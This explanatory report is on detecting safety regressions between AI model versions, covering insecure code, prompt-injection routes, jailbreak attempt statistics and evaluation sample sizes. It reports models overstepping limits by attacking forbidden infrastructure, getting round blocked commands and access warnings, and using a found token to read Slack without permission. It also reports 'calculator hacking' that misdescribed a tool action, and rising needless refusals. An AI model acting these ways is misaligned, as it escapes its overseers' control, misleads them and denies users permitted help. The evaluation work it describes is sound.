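Better averages again hid regressions on specific types of weakness. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini, an earlier small model from OpenAI, on most of the 16 types that caused the most trouble overall. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were also more likely than earlier models to write a search function that an attacker could overload. They used a flexible search method that can take far more computing time than the plain text search in earlier models' code. Several types of weakness were tested with only one or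 two tasks, so these results may not hold for other code. Still, Santos de Moura and colleagues reasonably recommend that developers compare each new model with its predecessor on every type of weakness.

The most recent results come from harder tasks. Wu and colleagues, several of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks, ranging from a single function to a large part of a project. Six leading agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored highest for code that both worked and was secure, at 25.1%. The researchers then retested four of the models with one added sentence asking for code without vulnerabilities.

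| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the reminder made the code much more secure with almost no loss of function. Part of the gap therefore reflects what people ask for rather than what the models can do. A developer could add such a sentence to its product's standing instructions, but more than half of the tasks would still lack a working, secure solution. In SusVibes, asking Claude 4 Sonnet to identify likely risks first raised its secure score only from 11.8% to 14.5% and cut its functional score from 57.0% to 50.0%.

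The models were best at preventing memory errors, writing working, secure code on 34.3% of those tasks. They did so on 0.7% of tasks where the danger was revealing private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programmers include memory checks anyway, whereas deciding what to withhold depends on a policy that wasn't in the request. If so, training models to pass functional tests would help prevent memory errors but do little to protect private information.

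Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Its two scores differed by 13 points on the short tasks and 64 points on the hard ones. Like OpenAI's scores on hard cases, these figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often everyday code is vulnerable.

### What a passed security test leaves open

As with red teaming, a failed attack doesn't prove that code is secure. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system that writes security tests automatically. Its tests found more than twice as many insecure programs among solutions to the BaxBench tasks as the original tests did. The developers checked all 71 new attacks by hand and found a fault in only one, so most of the extra failures were probably real. The new tests had gaps too. Unlike the original ones, they did not explicitly check for passwords stored in plain text.

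Test results also depend on the code already in a project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in projects whose existing code was either secure or insecure. On 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. The effect was far smaller, averaging 3.4%, when agents wrote a new web application beside insecure ones. A test suite of secure example projects could therefore overstate how secure a model's code will be at a firm with old, flawed software.

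When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaws they had copied 69.9% of the time. A model can therefore do well on a test of finding vulnerabilities and still write code that contains them.

### Measuring prompt injection by route

Prompt injection threatens the model and, through it, the user, who may never see the hidden instructions. If someone asks for a summary of an email, the model receives both the request and the email as text, and it has to follow the request while treating the email only as information.

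Hostile text can reach a model through connectors to the user's other accounts, such as email or file storage, through web pages found by search, and through results that function calls return from other software. For its August 2026 GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI tested known attacks on connectors and stronger versions on search and function calls. It found that Sol and Luna did about as well as its earlier Instant models.

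Separate scores for each attack route matter because an attacker can choose the weakest one. Suppose an old model resists 94% of attacks through each of three routes, and a new one resists 99% through connectors, 99% through search and 87% through function calls. The average rises from 94% to 95%, but attacks through function calls now succeed 13% of the time instead of 6%. If few customers use function calls, the problem would be even harder to see in an average weighted by use.

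Published tests have found large differences between attack routes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 seldom worked, while attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. SuperAlign published figures from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus that show an even larger gap between routes.

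| How Claude was working | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with a limited set of tools | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Coding with a limited set of tools | On | 200 | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | On | 200 | 57.1% |

Without safeguards, the average success rate after 200 attempts was 39.3% across the two settings. That number would badly mislead customers in either one.

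OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) dropped the connector, search and function-call tests because recent models had saturated them. For indirect attacks, which are hidden in third-party material, it gives a single average: the share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That is a large improvement, but the average can't show whether the model is still more vulnerable through one route than through others. Saturated tests can no longer measure improvement, but they are worth running even when the results aren't interesting enough to publish, because they can still detect that a new model is worse.

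### Why the number of attempts matters

With most failures, a small change in the rate makes a small difference to users. Attackers are different because they can ignore their failures and need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | Success rate of 1% per attempt | Success rate of 2% per attempt |
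|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% |
| 300 | 95% | 99.8% |

This regression roughly halves the number of attempts an attacker needs for an even chance of success, from 69 to 35. In a table of safety scores, it would appear as a drop from 0.99 to 0.98, which is easy to dismiss.

Real attempts are rarely independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts that attacks on Claude's computer-use agent would reach a 79% success rate after eight attempts, but Anthropic's testers recorded 78.6% after 200, probably because some situations were much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, a 1% average could mean that the attack always works in one situation out of 100 and never works in the rest, so repeating it would leave the success rate at 1%. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts. Testers therefore have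 to make the repeated attempts instead of calculating the result from the single-attempt success rate.

OpenAI does this in its tests of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help every time. In the August card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that such results vary more at high budgets, because the automated grader also has to be right every time. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of safe replies, a perfect model would still fail 39% of the time at a budget of 100. OpenAI described its results, including apparent regressions, as "directional rather than definitive".

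### Replaying known attacks

Testers can save an attack that works and try it on every later model. This makes a good regression test, because if a repaired weakness returns, the model's security has clearly regressed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers.

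The new rounds are necessary because a model's results on old attacks are a poor estimate of how well it resists unfamiliar ones. Developers can train a model on the attacks they know about, and the way testers collect attacks also favours the newer model. Suppose two models are each vulnerable to 50 of 1,000 possible attacks, and their weaknesses are unrelated. Testers build a test from the 50 attacks that work on the old model. The old model resists none of them and scores 0%. The new one is vulnerable to about 5% of them, or two or three attacks, and scores about 95%, although the two models are equally easy to attack.

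OpenAI acknowledges this problem in the Astra card. It used attacker models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse on them. To test whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attackers, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker that hadn't been used to produce Astra's training data. Astra also improved against separate attackers that could adapt over several messages and were quite different from those used in training. These results are better evidence than a replay of old attacks, though both sets of attacks came from OpenAI's own red-teaming.

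An outside test showed a smaller gain. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, used 1,810 prompt injection attacks from its 2026 competitions. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. If attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of roughly 3.5. In OpenAI's internal test, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18.

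Astra improved on both tests, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on which attacks were used. One possible reason is that OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker, both to train Astra and as the basis for its internal test. Gray Swan's attacks are also limited because they date from early 2026, before OpenAI released either model, and new attackers may use different methods.

### Can outside safeguards make up for a weaker model?

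Developers can fairly reply that attackers also face system-level safeguards, which OpenAI leaves out of its jailbreak tests. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed against a new model, up from 1% for the old one, but a better filter stops 95% of the attacks that succeed instead of 80%. The share of attacks that get past both the model and the filter falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, so the product is safer even though the model is easier to jailbreak.

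This works only if the filter is good at stopping the attacks that get past the model. A filter might stop 95% of all attacks but only half of the ones that get past the model, because the same tricks may work on both. Then 1% of attacks would get through, five times as many as before. So a developer can't estimate how many attacks will get through by multiplying the model's failure rate by the filter's average miss rate.

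Published evidence suggests that safeguards help, but not always enough. In Anthropic's tests of computer use, they reduced attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. OpenAI tested a simpler safeguard, instructions about when an agent must get the user's approval, on workplace tasks with confusing details and complex permissions. The instructions reduced harmful outcomes with GPT-5.6 Sol from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate was 3.4% without them, so the instructions did not make the weaker model as safe as the stronger one. These tasks tested for mistakes more than for resistance to an attacker, but they show how to compare models with and without a safeguard.

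Another approach is to estimate what an attack would cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000. Repeating the exercise on successive versions of a product would show whether attacks were getting cheaper, though a high cost for these jailbreaks would not prove that the product resists prompt injection.

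To show that safeguards make up for a weaker model, a developer would have to attack both the old and new products with their safeguards included, testing the chat app and the API separately. Both products would need to face the same number of attempts from attackers who know about the safeguards and can adapt to them. The developer would also have to count how many legitimate requests each product blocks. For code, it could compare the vulnerabilities that remain after an automated review and the review's false alarms.

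## How large must a test be to show that a model got worse?

Suppose a developer runs the same 300 safety prompts on two versions of a model. The old version fails on 15 of them (5%) and the new one fails on 24 (8%). The new model may be worse, or the testers may have happened to pick prompts that suit it badly. To tell which, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies standard statistics from other sciences to tests of language models. It treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger set that the testers could have used. The developer wants to know the failure rates for that whole set, and the 300 results only estimate them.

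### Why 300 prompts are too few

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to another. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 300) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so here it runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points. If the developer repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the rise is not statistically significant. But it also includes a rise of 6.9 points, which would more than double the failure rate, from 5% to 11.9%.

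The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the true failure rates are 5% and 8%, a test with 300 prompts per model has a power of only about 32%, so it would miss the regression two times in three. Researchers often aim for 80%, which requires this many prompts per model:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,050

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The last number is the difference to be detected. Because it is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

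| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Prompts needed per model (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 8% | 1,050 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,150 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

In a similar example with different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions. Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. A developer who wants to detect a difference that small in each of ten languages would need about 1,000 questions per language.

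These formulas also become unreliable in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes all 20 prompts in a test, the usual interval has zero width, which implies that the model never fails. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, allows a true failure rate of up to 16% in that case. With 300 prompts and 39 failures between the two models, a better method barely changes the interval, which runs from −1.0 to 7.1 points.

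### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Both models answered the same prompts, so treating their results as independent samples wastes information. A paired comparison uses that information by counting negative flips (prompts that newly fail) and positive flips (prompts that are newly fixed). The table shows two patterns of flips with the same totals of 15 and 24 failures.

| | Newly fail | Newly fixed | Fail with both models | 95% interval for the rise (points) |
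|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many changes | 20 | 11 | 4 | −0.6 to 6.6 |
| Few changes | 11 | 2 | 13 | 0.7 to 5.3 |

If the new model were no better or worse overall, each result that changed would be equally likely to have improved or worsened, like a coin toss. In 31 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 11 happens about 15% of the time, so the first pattern is weak evidence of a regression. The second pattern is much stronger evidence, because a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 happens only about 2% of the time in 13 tosses. This calculation is the exact McNemar test.

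Pairing can also reduce the number of prompts needed. To detect the three-point rise with 80% power, the developer would need about 890 prompts if changes followed the first pattern and 370 if they followed the second. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that with pairing, the variance of the difference is typically about the same as that of a single model's score. In this example, that would roughly halve the number of prompts an unpaired test needs, to about 530. Wang studied tests with right and wrong answers, so the saving may be different for safety tests.

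Outsiders usually can't do a paired comparison because system cards tend to give only totals. A developer could fix this without publishing any dangerous prompts by reporting how many prompts only the new model failed and how many only the old model failed.

### Running each prompt more than once

Some of these flips come only from the randomness in a model's answers. Suppose a model fails half the time on each of 30 prompts and never fails on the other 270. It will fail on about 15 prompts in any one run. If the developer runs the same model again, about seven or eight prompts that passed the first time will fail, and about as many that failed will pass.

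A model's verdicts on individual problems can change between runs even when its total score barely moves. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested whether models reject flawed engineering problems. Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 problems of one type in the first run and 8 in the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18.

Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this randomness, which is why Xu and Wu asked every question 50 times. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single answers to be significant. With paired comparison and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

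Suppose randomness accounts for three-quarters of the variance in the "many changes" pattern. Asking for five answers per prompt would then reduce the number of prompts needed from about 890 to 360, but the developer would have to collect and grade twice as many answers, about 1,800 from each model. This is worthwhile if good prompts are harder to obtain than answers. Developers could also make a model less random by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much its word choices vary. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour being tested.

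### When prompts resemble one another

Running each of 300 prompts 50 times gives 15,000 answers from each model, but the test still covers only 300 prompts. If testers wrote those prompts as ten variations on each of 30 scenarios, the test contains even less information, because a model that fails one variation will often fail the others.

The loss depends on the number of variations per scenario, m, and the correlation between results from the same scenario, ρ. Dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the number of unrelated prompts that would be equally informative. With ten variations and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 300 prompts provide about as much information as 81 unrelated ones.

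*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems built from templates. The standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points when 100 problems were drawn from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were drawn from only ten. Ordinary 95% intervals, which don't account for the repetition, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

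The correlation was about 0.74 for those templates but only 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project. A developer therefore can't assume a standard value for the correlation, but can estimate it from earlier models' results. Qiu found that results from as few as three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten for planning a test of a typical new system on the same coding tasks.

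### Mistakes by the grader

Developers often use another language model to decide whether each answer is safe. In the running example, suppose the grader catches 90% of real failures but also flags 3% of safe answers. The failure rate it reports for the old model is:

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.35%

The same calculation gives 9.96% for the new model. The apparent rise is 2.6 points instead of 3, and the measurement is noisier, so the developer would need about 1,800 unpaired prompts per model instead of 1,050.

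The developer can correct for these mistakes by having people check some of the answers and using those checks to estimate the grader's two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this and how to widen the confidence interval to allow for the limited number of human checks. Testing more prompts without more human checks cannot remove the uncertainty in the estimated error rates.

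Grading errors are more serious when they affect one model more than the other. Suppose both models really fail 5% of the time, but the new one often quotes a harmful request while refusing it. If this makes the grader flag 6% of the new model's safe answers, compared with 3% of the old model's, the new model's reported failure rate would be 10.2%, almost three points higher than the old model's. A larger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

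*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but two automated graders scored it about 12 points lower, with intervals that excluded zero. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 22 to 33 points lower. Using human-checked answers from each model put Gemma ahead again but overstated its lead. Two versions of the same model may be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but an update that changes a model's style could still affect how a grader scores it, so developers should have people check a sample of answers from both versions.

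### Running many tests at once

A release usually involves many tests, and some will show changes by chance. If a developer runs 40 independent tests at the 5% significance level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Half of false alarms would look like improvements, but the chance of at least one false regression is still about 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, the threshold falls to 0.125%. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 has about a 2% probability of arising by chance, so it would no longer count as significant. To detect the rise from 5% to 8% at this stricter threshold with independent samples, the developer would need about 2,200 prompts per model.

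The correction can change whether a real safety result counts as statistically significant. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared models' safety with and without training in step-by-step reasoning. One comparison had a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real change) of 0.0090, which is well below 0.05 but just above the corrected threshold of 0.0083 for six comparisons.

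A strict threshold prevents false alarms but misses more real regressions, which is a poor tradeoff if the failures are dangerous. A developer could instead flag every regression that is significant at the ordinary 5% level, then repeat those tests with fresh prompts. A false alarm would show up again in the same direction only about one time in 40.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "as safe"

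A developer that finds no significant regression may conclude that the new model is as safe as the old one. In its August 2026 system card, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as performing "comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)" to its predecessor on most kinds of forbidden content. These included extremism, where the share of safe answers fell from 0.943 to 0.906. This means the failure rate rose from 5.7% to 9.4%, a slightly larger increase than in the running example.

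The card gives no sample size or confidence interval for this result, so readers can't tell how large a regression the test could have missed. The six extremism scores in the table would all fit a test with just 53 prompts, on which the old model failed three and Sol failed five. Some larger test sizes fit too, so 53 is only a guess. If it is right, the confidence interval for the change would run from about 6 points better to 14 points worse.

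A non-inferiority test handles this uncertainty better. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest loss it will accept, and approves the new model only if the confidence interval rules out anything worse. With a margin of 2 points, the new model in the running example does not pass, because its failure rate could be up to 6.9 points higher. If both models really failed 5% of the time, the developer would need about 1,850 unpaired prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing.

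Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated both approaches in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. In each trial, an updated model was 2.2 points worse than the old one on one group of prompts, just over the allowed 2 points. They tested 512 prompts per group.

| Rule for releasing the model | Harmful releases, 1 group | Harmful releases, 32 groups |
|---|---|---|
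| Release unless the test detects excessive harm | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Release only if the test rules out excessive harm | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The first rule rewards poor testing, because a smaller or noisier test is less likely to detect harm. It also becomes more likely to miss harm in any one group as the number of groups grows, because correcting for multiple comparisons requires stronger evidence in each. The second rule needs no such correction when the new model must pass in every group. The simulated regression was deliberately close to the limit, and the first rule would catch a very large regression more often.

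Non-inferiority tests can also block good updates. When Zhang and colleagues tried their method on a small handwritten-digit recognition task, it kept the old model every time, even when the update was more accurate on average, because the tests were too small to rule out a loss. Developers need to plan larger tests or accept that some harmless updates will fail.

### Choosing the margin

A developer has to set the margin before anyone sees the results, or it could choose one that its model passes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of automated decisions, uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy but recommends a smaller one where mistakes are especially serious. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) uses 3 points to test whether a method for speeding up language models makes them less safe.

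If the old model fails 5% of the time, a margin of 3 points allows the new model to fail up to 8% of the time, which is 60% more often. A business might accept that for badly formatted answers, but a parent would probably not accept it for advice about eating disorders. The margin is partly a value judgement, like the weights in a single score.

Small losses can also add up. With a margin of 2 points, five updates in a row could each raise the failure rate by 1.5 points and still pass large enough tests. Together they would raise the rate from 5% to 12.5%. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed older version.

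### When failures are rare

A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n. A model that passes all 3,000 trials could therefore still fail about once in 1,000. If people had a million similar conversations with it every day, it could fail up to about 1,000 times a day.

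To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 trials without a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict such failures from much smaller tests. They estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did. A prompt that seems safe may still have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

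Jones and colleagues found that the highest failure probability among the prompts rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase, as it did from 6 to 4, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should fail about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. In practice, they fitted this trend to the ten riskiest prompts in each test.

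They tried the method on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were that close 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

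A developer could use such forecasts to find a serious risk before it appears in public use. But a forecast can be wrong by a factor of ten, so it can't reliably detect a doubling of the failure rate. The forecasts also depend heavily on the few riskiest prompts in the test and rely on later prompts being of the same kind, which may not hold when attackers change their methods or customers find new uses for a model. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than judging complete answers but only approximates the real danger.

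### What a small A/B test can miss

Rare situations are also a problem for A/B tests. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is relevant to the safety problem in the running example, and the developer gives each model 100,000 conversations, of which about ten will be relevant. At failure rates of 5% and 8%, the expected number of failures is 0.5 for the old model and 0.8 for the new one. The new model would have no failures about 45% of the time.

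To detect this regression with 80% power, each model would need about 1,050 relevant conversations, or 10.5 million in total. The developer can't reduce this number by pairing, because each conversation in an A/B test goes to only one model. Conversations from the same user may also resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number from different users.

A live test can therefore be much worse than an offline test at detecting a rare failure, even if it contains far more conversations than the offline test has prompts. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that a self-harm regression in simulated conversations had not appeared in online testing. It did not say how many relevant conversations the online testing included, so readers can't judge how reassuring that result was. Even in a large enough test, the developer would have to find the relevant conversations among millions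 of others and judge the answers correctly.

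## How can testers cover more of what matters?

Adding prompts to a test makes its result more precise, but it doesn't help with behaviour the test leaves out. A developer needs different tests to cover that behaviour. It can write some itself, based on its own rules, difficult conversations or past failures. It can also imitate real use more closely, or let other people try the model.

### Turning written rules into tests

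A developer's published rule is a good place to start because the developer has already decided how its model should behave. Testers then have to invent situations where the rule applies and decide which responses would break it.

Some rules are easy to test. In Codex, a second model reviews certain risky commands before they run. If it blocks one, the agent receives a message telling it not to try anything similar. To test whether GPT-6 Astra followed this instruction, OpenAI started each task just after such a refusal. The model passed if it stopped or found a safer approach, and failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a badly configured review system. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

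Other rules leave more room for judgement. In a related test, the model met a warning in its work environment, such as an "access denied" error, and failed if it tried to get round the warning to finish the task. Sol failed in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and some employers might have been happy for the agent to try another route, so the failure rates depend partly on how strictly OpenAI interprets its rule.

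A model can raise its safety score by refusing too many requests, so testers can pair dangerous requests with harmless ones on the same subject, as OpenAI did for biology.

| Biology requests | What counts as a pass | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe response | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual use | Safe response | 0.911 | 0.980 |
| Harmless | No needless refusal | 0.989 | 0.964 |

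Without the harmless requests, GPT-6 Sol would look better in every way. But needless refusals rose from 1.1% to 3.6%.

### Learning from difficult conversations and past failures

People who write tests from a rulebook may make the danger too obvious. Some of OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence therefore use long conversations in which the user's intent is clear from the whole conversation but not from any single message. A model that assesses each message separately would fail these tests.

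Testers can also build tests from user complaints. OpenAI collects conversations in which ChatGPT users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details, and has the new model answer again. It then measures how often the new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The second measure is useful because the new answer could fix the flagged error but introduce another.

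Testers can also turn a serious incident into a permanent test. In 2026, OpenAI models misbehaved while attempting difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest ExploitGym problems, in which a model must break into an assigned target and capture a hidden "flag". The testers planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which was off limits but easier to reach. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, though it captured the proper flag only 1.3% of the time.

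This test is broader than a replay of the incident because it checks whether a model will break a boundary when its real task is nearly impossible. But it has only two planted systems, and OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero does not prove that Astra would respect other boundaries. Tests built from failures also miss any harm that nobody noticed or reported. Like saved jailbreaks, they concentrate on the old model's weaknesses, which can make the new one look better than it is.

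### Asking what professionals would accept

Much professional work has no single right answer, so testers need to know whether people in the field would accept it. OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025 to test models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it. A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read or changes too much.

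These tests come closer than a multiple-choice exam to measuring what a business pays for. They are expensive to build because experts have to supply the tasks and the standards. Experts can also approve work with a hidden fault, such as a vulnerability, so checking whether experts accept the work can't replace a security test.

### Reporting results by user group

Until August 2026, OpenAI's system cards had no separate scores for teenagers. To create them, OpenAI turned its Model Spec's principles for how models should treat teenagers into stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. It then tested its models on some of the hardest examples from real use, including attempts to get round the rules.

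An answer comparing brands of vodka may be fine for an adult but not for a 14-year-old, so the graders needed a different standard as well as different conversations. Splitting an existing test by age would not have been enough. Grading was simpler in the election study that compared answers in English and Spanish, because voters need the same correct deadline in either language.

OpenAI now regularly reports the separate scores. The September card for Astra has them for six categories, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for a smaller model called GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on users under 18 too. OpenAI also built the teenage standards into Astra's main post-training, so the tests may have influenced how it trains models as well as how it reports on them.

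The scores measure how the model behaves with its protections for under-18s in place, so they still can't show what happens to a teenager whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult. Covering those cases would require a separate test of how well OpenAI estimates age. Reporting by group is also harder when a developer knows little about its users. It can usually tell which language someone writes in but may not know whether they have a disability, and collecting that information would create a privacy problem.

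### Replaying past use with a new model

All of these methods depend on someone deciding what to test. Deployment simulation avoids some of that by taking a large sample of past use and having the new model respond in place of the old one. For Astra, OpenAI simulated the work of its own employees in Codex:

1. It selected past tasks for which it could recover both the conversation and the files, and in which the agent had used at least one tool.
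2. It kept each conversation up to the final response and removed that response.
3. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final response, using the same Codex software that employees use.
4. When a model tried to use a tool, another language model supplied a plausible result. It could run code in a copy of the project, so the new model never touched live systems.
5. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

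A rating of 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the action, such as deleting stored data without asking, and would strongly object to it. Across 54,218 tasks, Sol received 73 ratings of 3 or higher and Astra received 34, or 53% fewer. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Less serious misbehaviour also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%.

Despite the overall improvement, the simulation showed that Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without permission. A tester might not have thought to check whether a routine debugging request would lead to a search for credentials.

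To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed a language model pairs of responses, one from the original conversation and one from the simulation, and asked which was real. It picked Astra's simulated response as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

### How well the forecasts matched real use

A developer can repeat the same measurements after release to check its forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions before looking at the results from real use, although the predictions relied on a software update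 made after the model's release.

The typical forecast was fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. If a problem occurs ten times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while OpenAI's tests built from hard conversations did so in seven, about as many as expected from guessing.

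The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

| Kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 | Simulation closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 |
| All | 11 of 20 |

The simulation was no better overall by the researchers' main statistical measure. Its advantage in forecasting large changes is valuable because those changes matter most to a release decision. But the developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change a lot, so it can't tell which forecasts to trust.

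The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 messages, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that better engineering could make the tests much more accurate.

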